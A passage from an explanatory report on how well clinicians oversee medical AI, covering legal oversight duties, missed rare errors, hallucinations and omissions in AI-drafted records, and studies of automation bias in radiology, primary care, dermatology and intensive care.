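| Cures Act: independent review of the basis for a recommendation | Manufacturer seeking the exemption | Reconstructing the reasons for the advice in the time available |
| California SB 1120: a professional determines medical necessity | Health insurer | Judging the case from the record without deferring to the software |
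| Texas SB 1188: review of all records created with AI | Practitioner | Finding errors in fluent text |
| Illinois therapy law: review and approval of AI treatment plans | Licensed professional | Telling a sound plan from one that only seems sound |
| Italy, Law 132/2025: the decision stays with the medical professional | Medical professional | Making a decision of one's own after seeing the model's advice |
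| South Korea, AI Basic Act: human supervision, with explanation where feasible | Operator of the AI system | Supervising a model whose results may have no usable explanation |

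## Noticing errors and failing systems

Article 14(4)(a) of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and malfunctions. A clinician would have to spot a wrong output among many correct ones and notice when the model as a whole has begun to fail. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe.

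### Why people miss rare errors

Attention declines over time, as it did within half an hour in Mackworth's clock test. A model can also draw a clinician's attention away from work that keeps them busy. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a 2010 review that describes complacency about automation as people giving less attention to whatever the machine is already handling.

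People also overlook things they are not looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. An overseer who checks a model for its known weaknesses could miss a new kind of failure in the same way. According to *The inattentional gap*, a model set to look for one finding may also leave out another that it would otherwise have reported, and research on automation bias predicts that the clinician will not catch the omission.

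Rare errors are harder to catch, even for people who are fresh and know what to look for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a search task resembling luggage screening. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. In the 1960s experiment with the slightly larger disk, observers also raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. This suggests that they had come to demand stronger evidence before reporting anything, not that their eyesight had got worse.

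Signal detection theory explains why a sensible person would do this. Suppose each output gives the overseer some degree of suspicion, expressed as a number. For correct outputs the numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For wrong outputs they follow the same curve centred on $d$, so a larger $d$ means that the overseer is better at telling right from wrong. The overseer overturns every output whose number is above a threshold $t$. If a missed error and a wrongly overturned output do equal harm, the threshold that leaves the fewest errors is

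$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

where $e$ is again the model's error rate. When half the outputs are wrong, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies midway between the two curves. As errors become rarer, the logarithm grows and the threshold rises. The table shows the result for an overseer with $d = 2$.

| Model error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Wrong outputs caught, per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs overturned, per 1,000 cases |
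|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 421 of 500 | 79 of 500 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% | 16 of 50 | 6 of 950 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 1 of 10 | 0.5 of 990 |

The overseer has the same ability in all three rows and sets the threshold as well as anyone could. At an error rate of 1%, nine in ten errors still get through, and the check lowers the total from 10 errors per 1,000 cases to about 9.5.

The best threshold is lower if missed errors are more harmful than wrongful overrides. If missed errors are 19 times as harmful, the overseer of a model with a 5% error rate should be as suspicious as the overseer in the first row. They would then catch 42 of the 50 wrong outputs but overturn about 150 of the 950 correct ones. A hospital might accept this if "overturning" an output only meant asking a colleague for a second look.

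The rarity of errors also affects how far experiments apply to ordinary practice. Researchers often plant errors densely so that they can measure detection with few cases. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used sets of reports with 127 planted errors, a higher density than the 14.6% error rate found in 800 consecutive real reports. The paper describes the results from the planted sets as "stress-tested detection capability". A test with many errors probably overstates the share of errors that human readers catch on a normal working day.

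### False alarms and alert fatigue

Even an accurate model raises mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, gives the example of software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in scans taken for other reasons. It detects 94% of the clots and correctly clears 95% of the scans without one. At a centre where 3% of patients have such a clot, 1,000 scans would produce about 28 true flags and 49 false ones, so 63% of the flags would be false.

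A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts that appear when they prescribe by computer. Many of these overrides were reasonable because the warning did not matter for that patient. The danger, usually called alert fatigue, is that a doctor who has dismissed 50 irrelevant warnings will also dismiss one about a real allergy.

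Designers often cannot solve the problem by making alerts rarer. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* notes that most sepsis and drug-interaction alerts are false in practice because missing a critical event is unacceptable. The same trade-off affects tools built to help overseers. In that study, a language model searched radiology reports for mistakes in three passes, which cut alerts from 192 to 88 without losing any detected errors. On one of the datasets, only 16% of the alerts pointed to a real error, so a radiologist would still dismiss most of them.

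### A heart-sound model that failed in stages

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice that a model is breaking down. Their 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians) each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visualisation of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

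Half the participants saw the advice before they heard the sound. The others had to classify the sound first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Their initial answers also showed how well people did without help.

Participants' accuracy with the model's advice fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the model would have done alone. In the other three, they did better than the model but worse than people without its advice. The model therefore failed one of the two tests of success described earlier in the first block, and the other in the later blocks.

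In the first block, participants also rejected a good deal of correct advice. The model was wrong on 10% of the sounds, and the participants on 18.5%. They must therefore have overturned about 9.5% of the model's correct outputs if they caught none of its errors, and about 20.6% if they caught all of them.

All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct whenever they rejected it. Their accuracy of 58.3% is therefore also the rate at which they caught wrong advice. Tossing a coin would have scored about 50%.

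Participants had thus rejected more than half of the advice in the last block, yet after the experiment only 6 of the 48 mentioned the system's declining reliability unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed reduced reliability. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. People can evidently correct individual outputs without realising that the system is failing, so catching many errors does not guarantee that anyone will stop a failing system.

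A clinician who never learns the right answers can judge a model only by how often they disagree with it, which is an unreliable signal over a few cases. Suppose a clinician is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the model. In ten cases, this clinician would disagree an average of 2.6 times with a model that is 90% accurate and 4.4 times with one that is 60% accurate. A few difficult cases could increase disagreement by the same amount. With a model that is always wrong, the clinician would disagree eight times in ten, which should be hard to overlook.

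Participants who judged first were best placed to notice such disagreements because they had recorded their own answer each time. But when asked, only 8 of those 24 reported noticing the decline, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the advice first. The judge-first group also did worse in the last block, with 52% correct against 65%. Their unaided accuracy had not fallen significantly, so much of the lost accuracy seems to have come from giving up correct answers after seeing the advice.

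Their confidence in their unaided answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the model. The gap between the two groups in the last block is weaker evidence, because each group had only 24 people, their scores varied widely, and the groups did not differ overall. Judging first did not help in this experiment, but the results give little reason to think it makes people worse at oversight.

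Over a third of the participants were students, and nearly half of all participants reported no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results, though stable unaided accuracy counts against this. Because two things went wrong at once in the last block, the researchers could not tell which mattered more. Participants also had no patient in front of them, and no vital signs that might have exposed a wrong answer.

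The failure was also unusual, because real models seldom go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A subtler fault would probably be harder to notice, although a clinician might have months to notice it. Half the sounds were abnormal and the model made at least one error in every ten cases, so the experiment did not test the effect of rarity. In that respect, the participants had an easier task than someone overseeing a good model.

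### Errors in text that reads well

An overseer reviewing a language model's draft has to look for hallucinations, which are statements the model made up. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher.

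The encounters were simulated and the clinicians were junior, so experienced doctors might do better with their own patients. The junior clinicians' failure to catch more errors when the stakes were higher is perhaps more worrying than their low average. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI in general, participants said they adjusted their checking to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. This is a reasonable way to divide effort, but it protects patients only if more effort finds more errors. The junior clinicians either did not try harder in the serious cases or tried harder without success.

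How well clinicians catch errors depends heavily on the type of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint from October, describes a trial at a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that either staff assembled from standard templates or a language model drafted and a doctor reviewed. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

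Doctors caught 82% of unsupported additions but only 27% of wrong expansions. A hospital that reported only the pooled rate of 55% would miss this difference. The numbers are small and come from a single centre, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Some doctors may also have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it seemed harmless. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records as seriously consequential. But the study included only 58 AI-drafted documents, so serious errors could occur in as many as 5% of such documents without appearing in the sample.

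A doctor will probably catch additions more easily than wrongly expanded abbreviations, because additions conflict with something the doctor remembers. A doctor who has just examined a child knows there was no rash, so a sentence about a rash stands out. But if a note says "MS", meaning mitral stenosis, and the draft says "multiple sclerosis", the wrong diagnosis appears where a diagnosis belongs, so the sentence still reads like ordinary medical prose. The draft no longer shows the abbreviation, so nothing prompts the doctor to check it.

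*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found the same kind of error in African primary care. Of 1,469 AI responses, 50 contained fabricated or inaccurate content, and 14 of those involved a misidentified drug or a wrongly expanded acronym. In one case the model expanded "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision". Most clinicians would notice that error in a note about a cough, but a wrong expansion that suits the patient's age and complaint is harder to catch.

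A one-word error in an AI summary can be clinically important yet hard to notice. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, report a summary that described the narrowing of a patient's aortic valve as moderate when the cardiologist's note said "severe". Both words are common in such notes, so someone reading only the summary would have no reason to suspect an error. The difference may decide whether the patient needs a new valve.

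### Missing information

Omissions are even harder to find, because the reader has to notice something that is not there. Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or wrong information 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the model had summarised. The physicians could only report omissions they noticed, so the true number was probably higher. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 with a tight limit on the length of its input, and newer tools may leave out less.

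Other studies of AI summaries have also found more omissions than hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) examined GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42% and omissions of relevant information in 47%. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta et al., 2025) counted sentences instead of whole summaries and found rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. Omission was also the most common error in the 800 human-written emergency radiology reports mentioned above.

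Kornblith and colleagues found that inventions were most common in the plan for the patient's care, and omissions in the history and examination findings. The errors' potential for harm averaged only 0.57 on a scale up to 7, but three scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. A doctor who reads only the plan carefully, because it determines what happens next, may not notice that the summary omits an examination finding that would have changed the plan.

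To find an omission, a reviewer has to know what the source contained. Doctors can check a letter about a patient they have just treated against memory, but to check a summary of an unfamiliar patient's chart, they have to open the chart, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing. Opening the chart takes more than five minutes on average, according to a study that Kahl and colleagues cite. Kahl and colleagues recommend treating summaries as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the chart.

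Answers based on medical literature pose a similar problem. Ashoo separates three checks: whether the cited source exists and contains the claim, whether the model interpreted it properly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. Citations are easy to look up, but a recommendation can be wrong even if every citation is accurate, and checking the conclusion may mean reconstructing the whole argument. Readers often take shortcuts instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

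### Why counting edits does not measure safety

Clinician review improves drafts in many settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which may explain why reviewers caught so many errors. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 physicians at a Kyoto eye department wrote discharge documents for six simulated patients. In most respects, experts rated AI drafts edited by physicians above documents physicians wrote from scratch. They rated unedited AI drafts lowest.

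The number of edits is weak evidence of careful review, though hospitals may be tempted to use it because their software can count edits automatically. In the paediatric trial, doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%) but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions uncorrected.

A low number of edits is no easier to interpret. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, point out that it may reflect good drafts, superficial review or automation bias. They describe a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted notes in which clinicians typically changed 9% of the text. About 18% of the notes had omissions, 11.5% had hallucinations, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if uncorrected. The 9% figure doesn't show whether clinicians corrected errors such as a wrong drug dose or only changed the style.

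Edits can also make a draft worse. In a South Korean study reported in JUCM, an urgent care journal, six emergency physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes. The edited notes scored higher than notes the physicians had written by hand. But the unedited drafts scored higher for completeness than the edited ones (4.34 out of 5 against 4.23), so the physicians had apparently removed some useful information.

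In the notation used earlier, an edit count combines corrected errors, $ec$, spoiled correct outputs, $(1-e)f$, and wording changes that neither fix nor introduce errors. It omits the uncorrected errors, $e(1-c)$, which are the ones that reach patients. Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited drafts with the final records. That alone would not reveal a missed error, because the error appears in both. Someone also has to check the text against the patient's chart, or know in advance where the errors are, as in a seeded-error test.

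### What a single clinician cannot see

Even a perfectly attentive clinician cannot see a failure that shows up only across many patients. Suppose an update to the stroke software raises its miss rate from 11% to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, someone would have to check the software's results for about 1,600 scans that show an infarct. If one scan in ten shows an infarct, collecting that many would take about 16,000 scans. A radiologist who reads 30 scans in a shift would need more than 500 shifts to reach that total, while a hospital group that performs 400 a day would reach it in 40 days.

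If the miss rate doubled to 22%, a radiologist would need about 600 scans, or 20 shifts, to notice. The radiologist would also have to keep a tally, because missed infarcts would rise only from one to two every three shifts.

A faulty risk score is also hard to recognise from a few patients. A physician who sees ten patients with a score of 30% should expect about three to develop the condition. If the true risk is only 20%, the physician should expect two. But even if the score were right, two or fewer of the ten would develop the condition 38% of the time. A score could also be accurate overall but badly wrong for one group, such as patients on dialysis, and a given physician may see only a handful of those patients in a year.

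Clinicians often do not learn how their cases turned out. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home because of a low risk score may never hear that another hospital admitted the patient two days later. Treatment can hide errors as well. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient recovers, the doctor may not be able to tell whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked.

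Hospitals could ask clinicians to report problems and then pool the reports, but clinicians may stop sending them. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel et al., 2025) describes an AI assistant that a European university hospital tested with 28 physicians and then made available throughout the hospital. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it, but users gave less feedback than during the pilot. The researchers concluded that voluntary reporting needs to be combined with automated monitoring.

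Schlicker and colleagues argue that providers and hospitals may be better placed than physicians to detect such failures, because they can use tools that track changes in disease prevalence and patient mix. Article 14 does not require the overseer to be the treating clinician, so a hospital can assign this monitoring to someone with access to the pooled results. If it assigns oversight only to treating clinicians, nobody will be able to detect a slow decline, however competent and attentive those clinicians are.

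## Following wrong advice

The AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias protects patients only if that awareness helps clinicians reject wrong advice. In most experiments, wrong advice leads some clinicians to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The size of the effect is hard to measure, because a clinician who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone.

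### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) separates errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it, such as when a radiologist reports an infarct on a normal scan because the stroke software flagged it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt, such as when a radiologist overlooks a real infarct because the software didn't flag it.

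Following wrong advice can lead directly to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

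Errors of omission are easy to make because a good model is usually right when it flags nothing. If one scan in ten shows an infarct, the stroke software at its first setting would leave 768 of every 1,000 scans unflagged, and 11 of those would show an infarct. The chance of an infarct is only 1.4% on an unflagged scan, compared with 10% across all scans. A radiologist therefore has good reason to relax when reading unflagged scans, but only the radiologist can catch the 11 infarcts the software missed.

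Researchers have studied errors of omission less than errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, but notes that the evidence of such harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. The two kinds of error are also harder to separate when a tool gives an output for every case. For example, a doctor who accepts the label "benign" for a melanoma follows wrong advice and, as a result, fails to act.

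### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

One proposed cause is anchoring, in which an initial figure or diagnosis biases later judgement towards it. A physician who sees "pneumonia" on the screen before examining the patient may read an ambiguous X-ray as confirming it, even while trying to judge independently.

Clinicians also follow wrong advice because doing so saves effort. *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". Accepting an answer takes a second, while checking it may mean opening the chart or repeating an examination.

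Clinicians may also defer to a source they believe knows more than they do. In the experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The researchers had not told participants whether anyone had validated the system, and think participants probably assumed it was validated and free of errors.

These causes call for different remedies. Hiding the advice until the clinician has given an opinion should reduce anchoring, and making the advice easier to check should help when clinicians follow it to save effort. Neither remedy does much for a clinician who thinks the model is better than they are. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants gave their own answers first but still seem to have abandoned many correct ones when the failing model disagreed. Deference to the model explains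 this better than anchoring or saving effort does.

### The mammography experiment of 2023

Later reviews cite *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that wrong advice can mislead even specialists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that guides what happens next, such as routine screening or a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

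Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers were right 81.3% of the time with correct suggestions and 24.8% with wrong ones. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The last group had only five readers, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

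The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the system's correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying it. Since 30% of the suggestions were wrong, the rates above imply that inexperienced readers chose the wrong category for about 38% of the 40 mammograms, more than the simulated AI did. Very experienced readers were wrong on about 29%, so their checking barely improved on the suggestions.

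The experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have done unaided, so these figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, and the 79.7% is accuracy with correct advice. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 60% alone, correct advice raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. If they would have scored 75%, wrong advice lowered it by about 55. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a screening product. Readers who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious, so they might be more likely to follow wrong advice from a more accurate system.

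A similar gap appears outside radiology. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. The gap again reflects both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice.

### Clinicians who would have erred anyway

A trial of simulated primary care consultations measured how often physicians reach the AI's wrong answer without seeing it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 voice consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The consultations covered 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and produced possible diagnoses, but displayed them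 to the physician only in consultations randomly assigned to show them.

Physicians' first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was wrong and visible to them. They made the same error in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where the suggestion was wrong and hidden, so the 57% alone is not evidence of strong automation bias. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = .09). This difference was not statistically significant, and the trial is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

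The correction is simple. Let $a$ be the share of clinicians who make a particular error after seeing it as advice, and $b$ the share who make the same error without seeing it. The advice accounts for $a - b$, and raw agreement, $a$, overstates its effect whenever $b$ is above zero. If nobody avoids an error because the AI suggested it, the share of otherwise unaffected clinicians whom the advice misleads is

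$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

In the primary care trial, the unadjusted difference is about 16 percentage points. About 21 of the 29 matches with the wrong advice would have been expected without the display, so about 8 can be attributed to the advice. The advice misled physicians in about 28% of the consultations where they would not have made the error alone, which is half the raw figure of 57%.

Physicians and the assistant were likely to make the same mistakes. The assistant worked only from the conversation, so if a physician did not ask about a recent flight, both would miss that risk factor for a blood clot. Many cases also had misleading presentations that could fool both. This seriously limits oversight, because clinicians are least likely to catch errors they would have made themselves.

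Correct advice had a similar effect. Assuming the suggestion was correct in all the remaining consultations, physicians matched it 82% of the time when they could see it and 64% when they could not, a difference of 18 points. The assistant helped overall because it was right more often than wrong. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones. One of the trial's authors works for the manufacturer.

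Some researchers still count every answer that matches an incorrect AI suggestion as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) did this in a study of residents reading breast images. By that rule, automation bias would also include the 19 matching errors that physicians in the primary care trial made without seeing the AI's suggestion.

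### How often advice changes a correct answer

A study can avoid much of this problem by recording the same clinician's judgement with and without advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on AI liability, cites a randomised study that did this with 40 clinicians diagnosing ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. Bauer takes this as an example of the AI Act's awareness duty failing in just the way the law anticipates.

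The clinicians read the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least 14 days apart. With AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 833 readings, correct advice replaced a clinician's wrong answer, and in 132, wrong advice replaced a correct one. These 132 were 45.5% of the 290 errors that remained with AI, but 1.7% of all 8,000 readings. The first percentage is high partly because the AI had removed so many other errors.

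The AI probably did not cause all 132 changes, because a clinician who reads a difficult scan twice may give different answers by chance. When the AI was wrong, clinicians also changed a wrong answer to a correct one, against its advice, in 0.8% of all readings. Subtracting these leaves a net loss of about 0.9% of readings.

Dermatologists in an online experiment were much less willing to change their minds. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked the 223 participants to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant. After each rating, participants saw the AI's advice and could revise their rating. The researchers had made 5 of the 24 recommendations wrong and had told participants that the system was 80% accurate.

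The dermatologists gave a wrong final answer in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, or 56%, close to the raw figure in the primary care trial. But 543 of those answers had been wrong before the advice appeared. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 82 cases, 14% of those they had initially answered correctly. The scoring also counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of these errors reflected indecision.

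Disuse did far more damage. When the dermatologists started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time, which left 1,245 errors that the advice could have fixed. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, while the AI alone would have scored 79%. The result shows that automation bias is not the only danger, although an online test with no patient and no consequences may give doctors little reason to reconsider. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found that ten described problems such as over-reliance and automation bias. It also found clinicians who distrusted AI or dismissed its alerts.

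*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) shows a much larger effect after correction, though it had only nine readers. They rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw at least some sign of an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) in 11 of 30 readings without AI and in 23 of 30 when shown the false alarm. Very experienced readers did so in 11 of 30 either way.

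The table compares these results. For the knee and skin studies, it counts any wrong final answer in cases where the AI was wrong.

| Study | Error after seeing wrong advice | Error without advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 80% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, family physicians | 57% | 40% | 16 points, not significant |
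| Aneurysm study, inexperienced readers | 77% | 37% | 40 points |
| Aneurysm study, very experienced readers | 37% | 37% | None |
| Knee MRI study, all clinicians | 33% | 23% | 10 points |
| Küper and colleagues, dermatologists | 56% | 49% | 7 points |

The corrected effects range from zero to 40 points, and the studies differ in too many ways for an average to mean much. The uncorrected error rates are a poor guide even to which effects are larger. The dermatologists and the family physicians have nearly the same uncorrected error rate, but the estimated effect of the advice is more than twice as large for the family physicians.

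### Accepting a recommendation or stopping it

Many overseers decide whether to approve a recommendation without making their own diagnosis. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested this arrangement with 59 nurses and 9 physicians, who each reviewed 21 short fictional cases. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After every decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points.

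Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). The system was wrong more often than right, but their stated trust fell only slightly over the 21 cases, even with the feedback. They trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. A vague doubt may not be enough to justify rejecting a recommendation when the reviewer has no better answer.

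The study has no unaided condition, so it cannot show how many participants would have reached the same wrong conclusion alone. The researchers also counted 50 missing responses as rejections, which may make the participants look slightly more critical than they were. Most participants were nurses, and the researchers warn that the task did not test participants' ability to diagnose or prescribe.

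Intensive care physicians did much better in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. In each of six scenarios, the physician chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for a patient with sepsis, then saw an AI recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

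Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior or second opinion, assuming a colleague would have intervened. If 5% of a real system's recommendations were unsafe, physicians stopping recommendations at the 83% and 29% rates would stop about 42 unsafe and 276 safe ones in every 1,000. Stopping a safe dose does not necessarily hurt the patient, since the physician may choose another safe dose, but a ward that stops recommendations this often gets limited benefit from the system.

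Several features of the study made the unsafe advice easier to reject than it might be in practice. The doses were extremely high or low, and the physicians had already chosen their own doses and were not rushed. They also knew that the system had not been tested prospectively, which gave them less reason to defer to it. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe doses may have inflated the stopping rate. A dose 20% too high for a patient with a weak heart would be harder to recognise as unsafe.

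Eye tracking of half the physicians showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when its recommendation was unsafe. They did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to investigate. They seem to have recognised the danger mainly by comparing the recommendation with what they already knew.

The two studies involved very different tasks, but the signal detection model from the previous section puts their results on one scale. The acceptance study's rates correspond to a $d$ of about 1 and the intensive care physicians' rates to about 1.5, both below the 2 assumed in the earlier table. If a model errs in 5% of cases, an overseer using the threshold that leaves the fewest total errors would catch less than 1% of the model's errors with $d = 1$ and about 11% with $d = 1.5$. To catch more, these overseers would have to overturn so many correct outputs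 that total errors would rise.

### Who is most easily misled, and when

Inexperience is the best-supported risk factor. Less experienced readers followed wrong advice more often in the mammography, aneurysm and knee studies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. The dermatologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI, which protected them from wrong advice but also meant they benefited less from correct advice.

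A hospital therefore cannot simply keep AI away from inexperienced staff, because they often have the most to gain. In the knee study, clinicians without sports medicine training improved from 79.0% to 95.5% with AI, while experts improved from 96.5% to 98.2%. Junior doctors may also compensate by asking for help. In the intensive care simulation, they requested a second opinion in 70% of scenarios, compared with 28% for senior doctors. This protects patients only if a senior colleague is available, which may not be the case at night.

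These experiments provide little direct evidence about time pressure. The intensive care physicians were under no time pressure. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the groups also saw different cases, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the limit. In the primary care trial, the assistant appeared to help less when physicians had handled more consultations in the previous two hours, but this could have been chance. Hurried clinicians probably check less, since checking takes time, but how much this affects their errors is unclear.

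People also tend to defer to advice that is hard to verify, according to research reviewed by Liu and colleagues. Risk scores are therefore a greater worry than image alerts, which a radiologist can check by looking at the image again. Difficulty does not always increase trust, however, since Choudhury and colleagues' participants reported trusting the AI's advice less on cases they found harder to diagnose.

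Clinicians are probably also more likely to follow wrong advice when the error is plausible. Researchers chose extreme unsafe doses for the intensive care simulation, whereas the primary care assistant's mistakes were not planted and often matched those physicians made unaided. A test that uses only crude errors is therefore likely to overstate how well clinicians resist bad advice in ordinary practice.

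### Whether awareness helps

The knee study came close to testing what the AI Act requires. Before the clinicians began, the researchers showed them examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system completely, especially when its confidence was low. A coloured bar beside each diagnosis showed the system's confidence. RSNA lists such confidence levels among the safeguards Dratsch suggested after the mammography experiment.

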